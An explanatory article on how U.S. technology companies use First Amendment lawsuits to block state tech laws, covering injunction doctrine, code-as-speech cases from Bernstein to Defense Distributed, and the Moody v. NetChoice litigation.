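# Constitutional lawsuits against technology laws, from social media to AI safety rules

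## How a lawsuit can stop a technology law before it takes effect

A constitutional challenge is a lawsuit that asks a court to rule that a law violates the Constitution. In the United States, technology companies and their trade groups often bring one before the law takes effect. They sue the official who would enforce it, the state's attorney general, usually in federal court. They usually argue that the law restricts or compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. They first seek a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops the state from enforcing the law while the lawsuit continues. Most of these suits have concerned social media, but more recent ones concern artificial intelligence.

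Two trade associations are frequent plaintiffs. NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta, Pinterest, X, Airbnb and PayPal, has brought most of the suits against state social media laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which shares some of NetChoice's members, often sues alongside it. Both were plaintiffs in the Florida and Texas cases that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024).

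Suppose that a state passes a law, effective 1 January, covering every company with a chat app, a program that answers what its users type. The company must open each conversation with a warning that long use may damage mental health, and it must block any reply about dieting when the user is under 18. The attorney general may seek a fine for each violation. Suppose also that the program's replies are somebody's protected speech, a point on which lawyers disagree.

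### Companies as speakers

The First Amendment's text restrains only Congress, but the Fourteenth Amendment extends its limits to the states, as the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). The First Amendment also protects companies. The Court has ruled that Florida could not make a newspaper print a candidate's reply to its criticism, and that California could not make a private utility enclose a consumer group's views with its bills. It relied on both rulings in *Moody* when it said that selecting and arranging other people's speech is itself a form of speech. But the protection depends on what the organization is doing. Law schools that objected to military recruiters on campus lost because a school does not speak when it hosts a job interview.

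States therefore often argue that their law regulates conduct rather than speech. Mississippi made this argument to defend a 2024 law that requires social media companies to check users' ages, get a parent's consent before a minor opens an account and limit minors' exposure to harmful material. Its attorney general compared the law to a Dallas ordinance on who could enter teenage dance halls, which the Supreme Court had upheld. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Fitch* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi rejected the comparison because people use social media, unlike dance halls, to take positions on public questions.

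The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement or speech integral to a crime, and a state may generally ban them.

### Who may sue, and when

A plaintiff in a federal court must have standing. That means an actual or likely injury, caused by the defendant, which a judgment would probably put right. The chat company need not break the law and wait for the fine. It can sue now if it intends to do something that the law forbids and faces a credible threat of enforcement. The cost of compliance counts as an injury as well, according to the Fifth Circuit's *NetChoice, L.L.C. v. Fitch* (2025), an earlier appeal in the Mississippi case. (The Fifth Circuit is the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.)

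A court can also refuse to hear a challenge that comes too early. California passed a law in 2024 that restricts personalised feeds for minors and will require platforms to determine users' ages from 2027. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California and other western states, refused to review the age requirement because the state's attorney general had not yet written the rules that would define it. The court treated any money the companies were already spending on preparation as a self-inflicted cost. If the chat law left the wording of its warning to a later regulation, a court would probably refuse to review the warning until that regulation was written, but the challenge to the blocking rule could go ahead.

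A trade association may sue for its members if at least some of them could have sued on their own, the suit serves the association's purpose, and neither the claim nor the remedy requires the members to take part individually. The last condition is the difficult one. The Fifth Circuit found it met because NetChoice could prove its facial claims with evidence from representative members. The Ninth Circuit was stricter about NetChoice's claim that California's feed restrictions were invalid as applied to its members. It reasoned that a feed is probably expressive if it carries out a platform's editorial policy but probably not if it merely responds to what users click on, so a court would have to look at each member's algorithm. NetChoice had named six covered platforms and described how three of them worked. An association of chat companies would have the same problem if a judge thought that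 the speech question depended on how each company had built its program.

### Facial and as-applied challenges

The plaintiffs must also decide how much of the law to challenge. In a facial challenge, they argue that the law is invalid as written, for everyone it covers. In an as-applied challenge, they argue that it is invalid only when applied to a particular plaintiff or activity.

Outside speech cases, a facial challenge almost never succeeds, because the plaintiff must show that the law would be valid in no circumstances or that it lacks a "plainly legitimate sweep". The U.S. Supreme Court applies a lower bar to speech claims, called the overbreadth test. The judge works out which actors and activities the law covers, sorts those applications into constitutional and unconstitutional ones, and strikes down the whole law only if the plaintiff shows that the unconstitutional ones substantially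 outweigh the rest. The test doesn't specify a ratio, and nobody has said how to count applications.

The test for a facial challenge is still demanding. In April 2025 the Fifth Circuit threw out a first injunction against the Mississippi law because the trial judge had not worked out its full reach, including whether it covered Microsoft Teams, Gmail, or Uber, where drivers and passengers have profiles and exchange messages. A judge reviewing the chat law would have to consider how it applies to a bank's help desk, a language tutor and a talking character in a video game. The ban on dieting advice, for example, would change nothing for the bank. If harmless applications like this make up most of what the law covers, the facial challenge fails, however bad the law is for a general-purpose chat app.

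The main reason to bring a facial challenge is that the plaintiff may rely on the speech of people who are not in court. The Ninth Circuit held that in an as-applied case, NetChoice could not argue that age checks would burden internet users at large, and that those users would have to sue for themselves. The Fifth Circuit, by contrast, lets a business assert its customers' speech rights when the violation also hurts the business. An as-applied challenge requires a record about the plaintiffs only, and judges in the Fifth Circuit generally decide it before the facial challenge. NetChoice added an as-applied challenge to its Mississippi complaint after the April defeat and in June won a new injunction on that claim alone.

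### The four questions

To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, that this harm outweighs the harm the order would do to the other side, and that the order serves the public interest. When the other side is a government, courts treat the last two requirements as one.

Most of the argument is about the first question. In a speech case, the answer depends heavily on how closely the court decides to examine the law, which lawyers call the level of scrutiny. The plaintiff must first show that the law burdens protected speech. The state must then justify the law in every row of the table except the last.

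| Test | Typical use | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws, which apply to speech because of its subject or message | The state: a compelling interest, pursued by the least restrictive means |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral laws that burden speech | The state: an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening much more speech than necessary |
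| *Central Hudson* test | Restrictions on commercial speech that is lawful and not misleading | The state: a substantial interest, which the law directly advances and does not exceed |
| *Zauderer* test | Compelled commercial disclosures | The state: the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
| Rational basis | Unprotected speech and ordinary economic regulation | The challenger: no conceivable rational ground for the law |

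The level of scrutiny a court applies often decides the case. *Free Speech Coalition* concerned a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. The Fifth Circuit applied rational basis review and let the law stand. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

Courts by default apply strict scrutiny to a law that singles out speech by topic, as the ban on dieting replies does, even if the state's motives are good. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) that the test is very difficult to satisfy, because a challenger can nearly always propose a less restrictive measure. In the challenge to Mississippi's law, NetChoice presented evidence that parents already had controls on routers, devices, browsers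 and apps, which the state could publicise. The state then had to show that those tools would be inadequate, and the judge found that it had not.

Intermediate scrutiny is easier for a state to satisfy than strict scrutiny, because the state need not choose the least restrictive means. The Ninth Circuit applied both tests to provisions of the California feed law. One provision barred platforms from showing minors how many likes a post had received. The court held that this rule was content-based, because a platform could display the post but not one particular fact about it. The provision failed strict scrutiny because the state could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. The other provision set minors' accounts to private by default. It applied whatever the message, so the court used intermediate scrutiny, and the provision survived although the judges conceded that it was "not perfectly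 tailored".

Courts apply a separate version of the middle test to commercial speech, meaning speech tied to the sale of goods or services. In December 1973 New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980), and courts have used the test from that decision ever since. A state can forbid misleading advertisements and advertisements for illegal activity without having to meet that test.

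The warning in the chat law raises a different problem because it is compelled speech, which is speech that the government forces a person or company to make. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to compelled speech because the government is dictating what the speaker must say. The state would invoke the exception that the Supreme Court made in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. Most disclosure laws survive once a court agrees that the *Zauderer* test applies, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, but courts disagree about which disclosures it covers. Many apply it to all sorts of factual product disclosures, while some judges would limit it to disclosures that prevent deception. When a disclosure fails the *Zauderer* test, some courts then consider whether it passes the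 *Central Hudson* test.

Chat companies would likely argue that a required warning is not "uncontroversial." In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule that made shops warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket, even though people disputed the danger. As Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, courts later struck down required cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Given those precedents, courts could either uphold or strike down a warning that chat apps may damage mental health. A warning that only told users they were talking to a machine would be much easier for the state to defend.

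Complaints seldom rest on speech alone, and any of the following claims may also show a likelihood of success:

- **Vagueness:** a law violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence cannot tell what it forbids.
- **Takings:** the government may not take private property, which can include trade secrets, without just compensation.
- **Interstate commerce:** a state may not discriminate against commerce from other states or burden it excessively.

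NetChoice has also argued that a federal statute, Section 230, overrides part of the Mississippi law. This argument does not depend on the Bill of Rights.

### Harm and the balance of interests

Irreparable harm is hard to show in most lawsuits, because money can make up for a loss later, but it is easier to show in speech cases. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), which concerned public employees who faced dismissal over their party allegiance, the Supreme Court treated the loss of First Amendment freedoms "for even minimal periods of time" as irreparable. A plaintiff that shows a likely speech violation has therefore usually shown irreparable harm as well. Companies also argue that a state's immunity from suit may prevent them from recovering what they spent on obeying an invalid law. Dreamwidth, a small blogging site and NetChoice member, told the Mississippi court that the law threatened its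 ability to keep operating.

A plaintiff who shows that it will probably win its case tends to win on the remaining questions too, since many courts say that protecting free speech is always in the public interest. But the state can reply that, in the Supreme Court's view, it also suffers irreparable injury whenever a court blocks a law passed by its elected representatives. That reply can matter. In July 2025 NetChoice asked the Supreme Court to let the second Mississippi injunction take effect again after the Fifth Circuit had paused it, and on 14 August the justices refused without giving a joint explanation. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, concurring in *NetChoice, LLC v. Fitch* (2025), wrote that the law was likely unconstitutional but that NetChoice had not sufficiently shown that the balance of harms favoured it. He spoke only for himself and said little about what was missing, but his opinion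 suggests that showing a law is likely unconstitutional may not be enough to block it.

### Whom the order protects

An injunction is a court order to the defendant, and for a long time some federal judges issued injunctions that barred the government from enforcing a policy against anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court largely ended that practice in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), which arose from an executive order on birthright citizenship. The majority held that these "universal injunctions" likely exceed the powers Congress gave the federal courts in 1789. A judge may give complete relief to each plaintiff with standing, and people outside the case may benefit only incidentally. Plaintiffs who want to protect a larger group can bring a class action, but they must first show, among other things, that the group's members have legal or factual questions in common and that its representatives will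 protect everyone's interests.

*CASA* changed less for the technology suits than it might seem. The first Mississippi injunction rested on a facial challenge, yet it barred enforcement only against NetChoice and its members. The second, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi issued nine days before *CASA*, was narrower still and protected only eight listed members: Dreamwidth, Meta, Nextdoor, Pinterest, Reddit, Snap, X and YouTube. It did not cover TikTok, which did not belong to NetChoice. In MediaPost's *Mississippi Can't Enforce Social Media Law Against Meta, YouTube And Others*, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that any action against a non-member would be challenged immediately. The existing ruling would help such a company, but another judge would not have to follow it.

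A chat start-up outside the association would thus have to comply on 1 January or bring its own lawsuit. Members may not be protected either if the association's complaint does not identify them. The government argued in *CASA* that courts cannot protect such members, and the Supreme Court left the question open, so an association has good reason to name the companies it wants to protect.

### The appeal

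A federal statute lets the losing side immediately appeal an order that grants or refuses an injunction. The appeals court defers to the trial judge's findings of fact but corrects errors of law, including a wrong choice between strict and intermediate scrutiny. The underlying lawsuit continues towards a final judgment whatever the appeals court decides.

Months can pass before that decision, so both sides fight over whether the law can be enforced in the meantime. A state that has lost asks the appeals court to pause the injunction. A company that has lost asks for an injunction pending appeal, which blocks the law until the court has decided the appeal. These interim orders can matter as much as the rulings they precede. In California the trial judge left most of the feed law standing on 31 December 2024, then halted all of it two days later to give NetChoice time to appeal. According to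 NetChoice, the Ninth Circuit issued its own order blocking the entire law on 28 January 2025. When the court ruled on the appeal on 9 September, it sided with the state on nearly everything in dispute. By then, California had been unable for more than eight months to enforce provisions that the judges saw no reason to block. In Mississippi the interim order helped the state. SCOTUSblog reported that the Fifth Circuit suspended a 29-day-old injunction in a brief order on 17 July 2025.

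## How courts came to treat computer code and data as speech, 1996 to 2014

A court first decides whether a law burdens speech and, if it does, how closely to examine the law. The first step is easy for a newspaper but harder for a computer program, which is both expressive and functional. A programmer can read the code to learn how something works, and a machine can run it. In three appeals between 1999 and 2001, two about encryption and one about DVDs, judges had to decide how much the code's function should count against the First Amendment claim.

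### Encryption code and export licences

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. It turned a one-way hash function, a formula that scrambles data irreversibly, into a method for encrypting messages. When he asked whether he could publish it, the State Department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export it. The Commerce Department took over encryption licensing in December 1996, and its rules treated posting a program on the internet as an export if people abroad could download it. They also covered code on a floppy disk, but not the same code printed on paper.

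Bernstein sued, and a federal trial judge in California ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech. Source code is the text programmers write in a language such as C. A computer can run it only after another program translates it into machine instructions, called object code. In 1997 the judge ordered the Commerce Department to stop enforcing the encryption rules, but a stay kept the order from taking effect during the government's appeal.

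Two of the three Ninth Circuit judges sided with Bernstein. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, relied on statements from cryptographers that they use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Bernstein's program, Snuffle, suited this argument well because he had left out the hash function, and the program could not encrypt anything until somebody added one. He was also making a political point. The government restricted encryption programs but not hash functions, and he had shown how easily a hash function could be turned into an encryption program. But a completed version of Snuffle would hide messages from anyone, including American intelligence agencies, and the government wanted to control that function.

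The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can direct a machine without informing anybody. Fletcher first answered that a computer cannot use source code directly, which is a weak reply because translating the code into a form the computer can run takes a few keystrokes. Her better answer was that if "one drop" of functionality cancelled all protection, the government could censor speech itself as soon as computers began to obey spoken commands.

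Her ruling was still much narrower than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. Fletcher wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she left open whether the export rules were content-based. She objected to the licensing system as a prior restraint, meaning that it required official permission before publication. Officials had unlimited discretion, they faced no deadline once an application had gone to the President, and courts could not review their decisions. Judge Nelson, dissenting, called encryption code a building tool that most people want to use rather than discuss. He thought that Bernstein might well win a challenge to the rules as applied to him, but should not have been allowed to challenge them on their face.

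Later in 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Bernstein* and withdrew its narrow opinion. The government loosened its export rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place because the dispute was moot, as Judge Krause recounted in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). *Bernstein* binds no court, but lawyers still cite it as the origin of the idea that code is speech.

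Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same rules in Ohio. He taught encryption in his computer law class and worried that he might have to turn foreign students away, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. He also wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. The trial judge ruled for the government because most people obtain such code for what it does, and Junger's programs could encrypt messages as well as teach.

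The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Martin reasoned that musicians communicate through scores, even though few people can read them, and that programmers communicate through source code in the same way. The code's function mattered only later, when a judge applied intermediate scrutiny to the restriction. The Sixth Circuit didn't reach that stage. The government had just amended its rules, so the court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether Junger could still bring a facial challenge.

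### The DVD case

The third appeal concerned how much protection code receives as speech. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts film DVDs. Eight film companies sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 federal law that forbids distributing tools for breaking copy protection. After a trial, they won a permanent injunction against posting the program or linking to it.

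In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed with Corley that the code of DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs, was speech, but ruled against him. Programmers could read the code to learn how DVD encryption worked, but a person could also run it to unlock a film without learning anything. The court held that the copyright law applied to DeCSS only because of the program's capacity to make a computer decrypt a disc. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

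The judges also considered who or what the code was meant for. According to Krause, they held that a programmer's instructions to a machine are never speech, a program's communication with its user sometimes is, and code that one programmer sends to another generally is. This approach came from a case the year before, in which the Second Circuit denied protection to trading software because the seller meant customers to follow its buy and sell signals without thinking them over.

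*Corley* is the most useful of these cases to a legislature. Of the three, it is the only appeals ruling still standing that decided whether a restriction on code was valid, and it upheld the restriction. But a law aimed at what code does can still catch people who only talk about the code. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes critics' example of Edward Felten, a professor who had decrypted software that protected digital music and was threatened with liability if he presented his findings.

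### Video games, prescription data and search results

A decade later the U.S. Supreme Court considered another kind of software, video games. In 2005 California had banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. Trade associations for the game industry sued before the law took effect, and it never did. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court ruled 7–2 for the associations. The majority gave games the same protection as books and films because games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's actions in a virtual world.

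In *Brown*, California asked the Court to recognise violent material for children as a new category of unprotected speech. The majority refused and applied strict scrutiny. The law failed that test because the state's studies showed at best a correlation between violent games and small effects on aggression, and because the state had not restricted violent cartoons. Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law was invalid, but because it was vague, and he warned against assuming that a new medium affects people as older ones do. *Brown* established that what a program shows its user can be speech. The Court did not have to decide how the First Amendment applies when a state objects to what a program makes a machine do, because California objected to the violence on the screen.

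*Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011) concerned pharmacy data on which drugs each doctor prescribed. Data companies bought the records and leased reports on them to drug makers, whose sales representatives used the reports to tailor their pitches to individual doctors. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug makers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented. It still let researchers and others have the data. The Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three because it singled out one kind of message, marketing, and one kind of speaker, drug makers.

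Krause argues that *Sorrell* did not decide whether data is speech, although technology companies often quote a sentence in the opinion that treats creating and sharing information as speech. The majority saw a strong argument that the prescription records were speech, but assumed for its holding that they were a mere commodity. Vermont lost because it was trying to suppress sales messages it disliked. On this reading, a privacy law that restricted the same data for every buyer would be much safer from constitutional challenge.

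In *Zhang v. Baidu.com Inc.* (2014), a company used the speech argument against private citizens. Eight New York writers who promoted democracy in China sued Baidu, the Chinese search engine, for leaving their work out of its U.S. results. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal trial court in Manhattan dismissed the case. He compared a search engine that ranks and omits pages to a newspaper editor who picks stories. He reasoned that the use of software made no difference because people had written it and built their judgments into it.

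*Zhang* is a weak precedent despite the attention it gets. One trial judge decided it, no legislature had passed a rule about search results, and the plaintiffs themselves accused Baidu of making a political choice. Furman did not decide whether every search ranking is protected. His reasoning is also hard to apply to a chatbot's replies, because nobody selects them from existing pages.

### The *Lochner* objection

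Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *Sorrell*, thought the Court was repeating the mistake it had made in *Lochner v. New York* (1905). There it struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in the name of freedom of contract, which the Constitution does not mention as a general right. Courts voided other labour and business laws on similar grounds until the late 1930s. Breyer saw Vermont's law as ordinary economic regulation with an incidental effect on sales talk. He argued that if judges examined every such law closely, they would again be substituting their own economic views for the legislature's.

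The legal scholar Amanda Shanor developed the point in *The New Lochner* (2016). Almost everything people do in an economy involves communication, such as signing contracts, printing labels, quoting prices and giving advice, so a right against regulation that covered all communication would have no clear limit. Regulating technology companies raises this problem more than regulating bakeries does, because technology companies' products consist almost entirely of code and data.

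Justice Anthony Kennedy answered Breyer in the *Sorrell* majority opinion. Quoting the dissent in *Lochner*, he granted that the Constitution does not enact any economic theory, but added, "It does enact the First Amendment." This is a good reply to the charge that judges are inventing a right, but it does not help much with Shanor's question of how far the right extends.

Law professor Jane Bambauer's *Is Data Speech?* (2014) has a better answer. It proposes that in doubtful cases courts look at why the state is regulating. A rule designed to stop people from learning something should face First Amendment scrutiny even if it restricts only raw data. A safety rule for a machine that runs on code would not, unless the state's real aim was to restrict the knowledge in that code. This test is hard to apply because many technology laws have both aims. The export rules in *Bernstein* were meant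 to keep working encryption from foreign governments, which could get it from either a program or the knowledge to write one.

Defenders of broad protection also point out that raising a speech claim doesn't guarantee winning. In Corley's case, the court treated his code as speech but left the injunction against him in place. Their point holds for final judgments, but even a weak claim can delay a law for months, as happened with California's feed restrictions.

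### Gun-printing files and the Third Circuit's new test

Courts can also deal with the *Lochner* problem at the outset by refusing to treat purely functional code as speech. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, did so in 2026.

The plaintiff, Defense Distributed, is a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing firearms, such as a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. It first fought the State Department, which had ordered it in 2013 to take the files down under the export rules once used against Bernstein. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused a preliminary injunction because of the risk to national security, without deciding whether the files were speech. The federal government settled in 2018. As *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts, New Jersey then sent the company a cease-and-desist letter and made it a crime to give such files to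 anyone in the state without a gun manufacturer's licence.

After years of dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, a New Jersey trial judge dismissed it in 2023. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit unanimously affirmed. Krause accepted that code can be speech but held that a court may not presume it. Lee Tien had argued for such a presumption during the encryption cases, as Robert Post's *Encryption Source Code* (2000) recounts. In the Third Circuit, a plaintiff must now show that the restricted use of the code expresses or communicates ideas. The judge looks at five things:

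- what kind of code it is, such as source code or object code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom, or with what machine;
- what purpose the code has;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to musical scores because a score has no purely functional use. She conceded that code can instruct as well as operate, but argued that robbing a bank can also teach people how to rob banks. She instead compared code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as technical products even though they convey information. She added that presuming all code is speech would cast doubt on laws against computer viruses and ransomware.

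Defense Distributed lost because it did not explain in its complaint what its files were. Some were plain text about federal gun laws, which New Jersey's statute did not cover. Others were design files, but the company did not make clear how they worked. The trial judge had invited the company to add the missing facts, and it had declined.

Both sides have overstated the result. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) presents the ruling as a constitutional endorsement of laws restricting the distribution of gun-printing files, but the court never decided whether those files are speech. Everytown had backed New Jersey in the case. The Second Amendment Foundation, Defense Distributed's co-plaintiff, blames the dismissal largely on technicalities in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing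 Lawsuit* (2026). Its account omits the new test, which will bind trial judges in later cases. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) is more accurate in saying that technology companies can now claim protection for code in the Third Circuit, but only as far as judges find it expressive.

The two plaintiffs have asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, their lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that the Third Circuit should have considered what code does when deciding whether the government may regulate it, not when deciding whether it is speech. Courts treat a threat as speech even though it frightens people, and then ask when the government may punish it. Blackman and Flores would treat code the same way, as the Sixth Circuit did. They also object that the new test makes plaintiffs include something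 close to expert testimony in the complaint, before they can gather evidence. That burden is real, although this company passed up an easy chance to meet it.

The two appeals courts do conflict, though the conflict is somewhat narrower than the petition suggests, because *Junger* concerned source code and Krause doubted that design files fit neatly into that category. According to Blackman and Flores, a federal judge in Florida adopted the new test two weeks after the ruling and refused to temporarily block a restriction because the plaintiffs had not pleaded enough facts.

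New Jersey at first waived its right to answer the petition, but the justices asked for a response. The state filed its opposition on 25 November 2026, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), and the justices had not ruled by 2 December. For now, a programmer in Ohio can begin a lawsuit with a strong presumption that source code is speech, while one in New Jersey has to prove it. Neither state's federal appeals court has considered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which people can barely read.

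## Florida, Texas and the Supreme Court's ruling in Moody v. NetChoice, 2021 to 2026

In 2014 a trial judge in Manhattan compared Baidu's search engine to a newspaper editor. Ten years later, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court made a similar comparison about the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. The case concerned 2021 laws in Florida and Texas that limited content moderation, which is how platforms remove, rank and label users' posts. Republican leaders in Texas thought that platforms suppressed conservative views, and grew more insistent after Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump following the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, as The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. Florida's governor and legislators also complained of liberal bias, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026).

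### What the two laws required

Florida's law, SB 7072, covers internet platforms with more than $100 million in yearly revenue or at least 100 million monthly users worldwide. It defines a platform so broadly that it may reach online shops, payment apps and email as well as social media. The legislature exempted companies that own theme parks, which NetChoice attacked as a favour to Disney and Universal. Under the law, a platform:

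- may not ban a candidate for public office;
- may not use algorithms to move posts by or about a candidate up or down a feed;
- may not remove, label or demote a sizeable news outlet's posts because of their content;
- must apply its own standards consistently, and may change them only once every 30 days;
- must let users opt out of algorithmic ranking;
- must give users a "thorough rationale" within seven days of removing or altering their posts;
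- must publish its standards.

A platform that suspended a candidate faced fines of up to $250,000 a day, according to ITPro's *Judge blocks Florida's social media law*. Users could also sue for up to $100,000 per violation over inconsistent moderation or a missing explanation.

Texas's law, HB 20, covers fewer companies than Florida's. It applies to social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States, but not to email providers or sites that mainly publish material they choose themselves. Its central rule is that platforms may not block, remove, demote or otherwise "censor" a post because of its viewpoint. The law makes exceptions, including for unlawful speech and specific threats of violence against certain groups. Texas's solicitor general told the Supreme Court that a platform could delete every post about Al-Qaeda, but could not delete only the posts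 supporting it. A platform must also tell users why it removed a post and decide their appeals within 14 business days. Users and the attorney general can sue for a court order but not for money.

### Why the appeals courts disagreed

NetChoice and CCIA sued over both laws before they took effect. Judge Robert Hinkle blocked most of Florida's law on 30 June 2021, the day before it was due to take effect. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Florida’s ‘deplatforming’ statute suffers early setback in federal court* recounts that, at a hearing earlier that month, Hinkle declined to put the state's lawyer "on the spot" by asking whether the lawyer had ever dealt with a worse-drafted statute. Judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas law on 1 December 2021. Both judges thought the laws probably interfered with the platforms' editorial judgment.

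The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, upheld most of Hinkle's injunction on 23 May 2022. It reasoned that a platform expresses a view about what deserves an audience when it removes or demotes a post. Florida wanted to offset that view, which the court did not consider a legitimate state aim. The court therefore concluded that the restrictions on moderation would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny. It let Florida enforce several milder rules, including requirements that platforms publish their standards, announce changes to them and tell users how many people have viewed their posts.

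The Fifth Circuit ruled for Texas by two votes to one on 16 September 2022. It held that the platforms' moderation was not speech, and likened platforms to "indispensable conduits" for information rather than to newspapers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*. The court added that even if moderation were speech, Texas could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas. The two courts thus disagreed about whether moderation is speech and whether a state may try to change the mix of opinions online.

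The Eleventh and Fifth Circuits also disagreed about the duty to explain removals, although both applied the *Zauderer* test for compelled disclosures. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned that a platform might make millions of these decisions a day, and that having to explain each one could discourage it from moderating. The Fifth Circuit thought that the platforms needed only to "scale up" their existing complaint systems.

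Texas had been able to enforce its law for 20 days in May 2022. On 11 May, four months before its full ruling, the Fifth Circuit suspended Pitman's injunction in a brief order. NetChoice and CCIA filed an emergency request with the Supreme Court, which cancelled the suspension on 31 May, also without a full opinion. That order restored the injunction but did not decide whether the law was valid. When the Fifth Circuit ruled for Texas in September, the same three judges agreed to put their decision on hold while the plaintiffs went to the Supreme Court, according to CCIA.

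### Why all nine justices sent the cases back

The Supreme Court took both cases to resolve the conflict and decided them together on 1 July 2024. It unanimously threw out both appeals rulings, including the one NetChoice had mostly won. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that NetChoice had brought facial challenges, but both sides had argued mainly about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and the appeals courts had followed them. Neither court had worked out what else the laws covered, decided which applications were invalid, and weighed those against the rest.

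If a judge tries to do this for Florida's rule on candidates' posts, Facebook's main feed is the easiest application to assess, because Facebook ranks and removes posts there under its own written standards. The rule would override those choices, so this application is probably invalid. Facebook also carries direct messages, and Kagan suggested that delivering them may involve too little editorial choice to count as expression. If so, Florida could forbid Facebook from suppressing a candidate's private messages even if it could not dictate where the candidate's posts appear in the feed.

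Other services are harder to assess. Venmo, a payment app, displays users' transactions to their friends. The judge would first have to decide whether Florida's definition includes Venmo, and then whether the app expresses anything in how it handles those transactions. The justices asked similar questions about Gmail's filters, customer reviews on the online marketplace Etsy, and Uber. The U.S. solicitor general, who supported NetChoice, admitted that her team had wondered whether the Florida law covered Gmail.

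The judge would then have to repeat the exercise for the duty to explain removals, because a different test applies. The issue is whether the explanations burden expression too much, which may depend on how many a service must write. YouTube deleted more than 6 million videos in one quarter of 2021, while a marketplace that rarely removes a review would have little to explain. Texas said that a short automated notice would satisfy its law. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a separate opinion that many platforms already send such explanations to comply with the European Union's Digital Services Act, so the courts could check whether sending them has made the platforms moderate less.

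Even after this work, the judge would not know how much weight to give each application. Kagan allowed that the laws might principally regulate the main feeds, and that the feeds might deserve to be weighted accordingly. On that approach, NetChoice could win even if the laws were valid for a long list of minor services. A judge who gave every service equal weight might reach the opposite result. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined Kagan's opinion, called this kind of analysis "a daunting, if not impossible, task" and advised platforms to bring as-applied challenges about particular features.

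NetChoice was partly to blame for the thin record. It had opposed Florida's request for time to gather evidence, and its first declarations in the Florida case named only Etsy, Facebook and YouTube as covered services. At the Supreme Court it also named Gmail and Uber, which made Florida's law look broader but also suggested that more of its applications might be valid. Texas did little to clarify the scope of its own law, as its solicitor general said he did not know whether HB 20 covered anything besides Facebook and YouTube.

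NetChoice argued that none of this should matter because the states had only disputed whether their laws regulated speech. All nine justices rejected that argument, but they differed on the history of the case. Kagan wrote that no party had focused on the facial question in the lower courts, while Alito cited several briefs in which Florida and Texas had said that NetChoice could not prove a facial case. The record he cites supports him on this, but the states had mostly argued that moderation was not speech.

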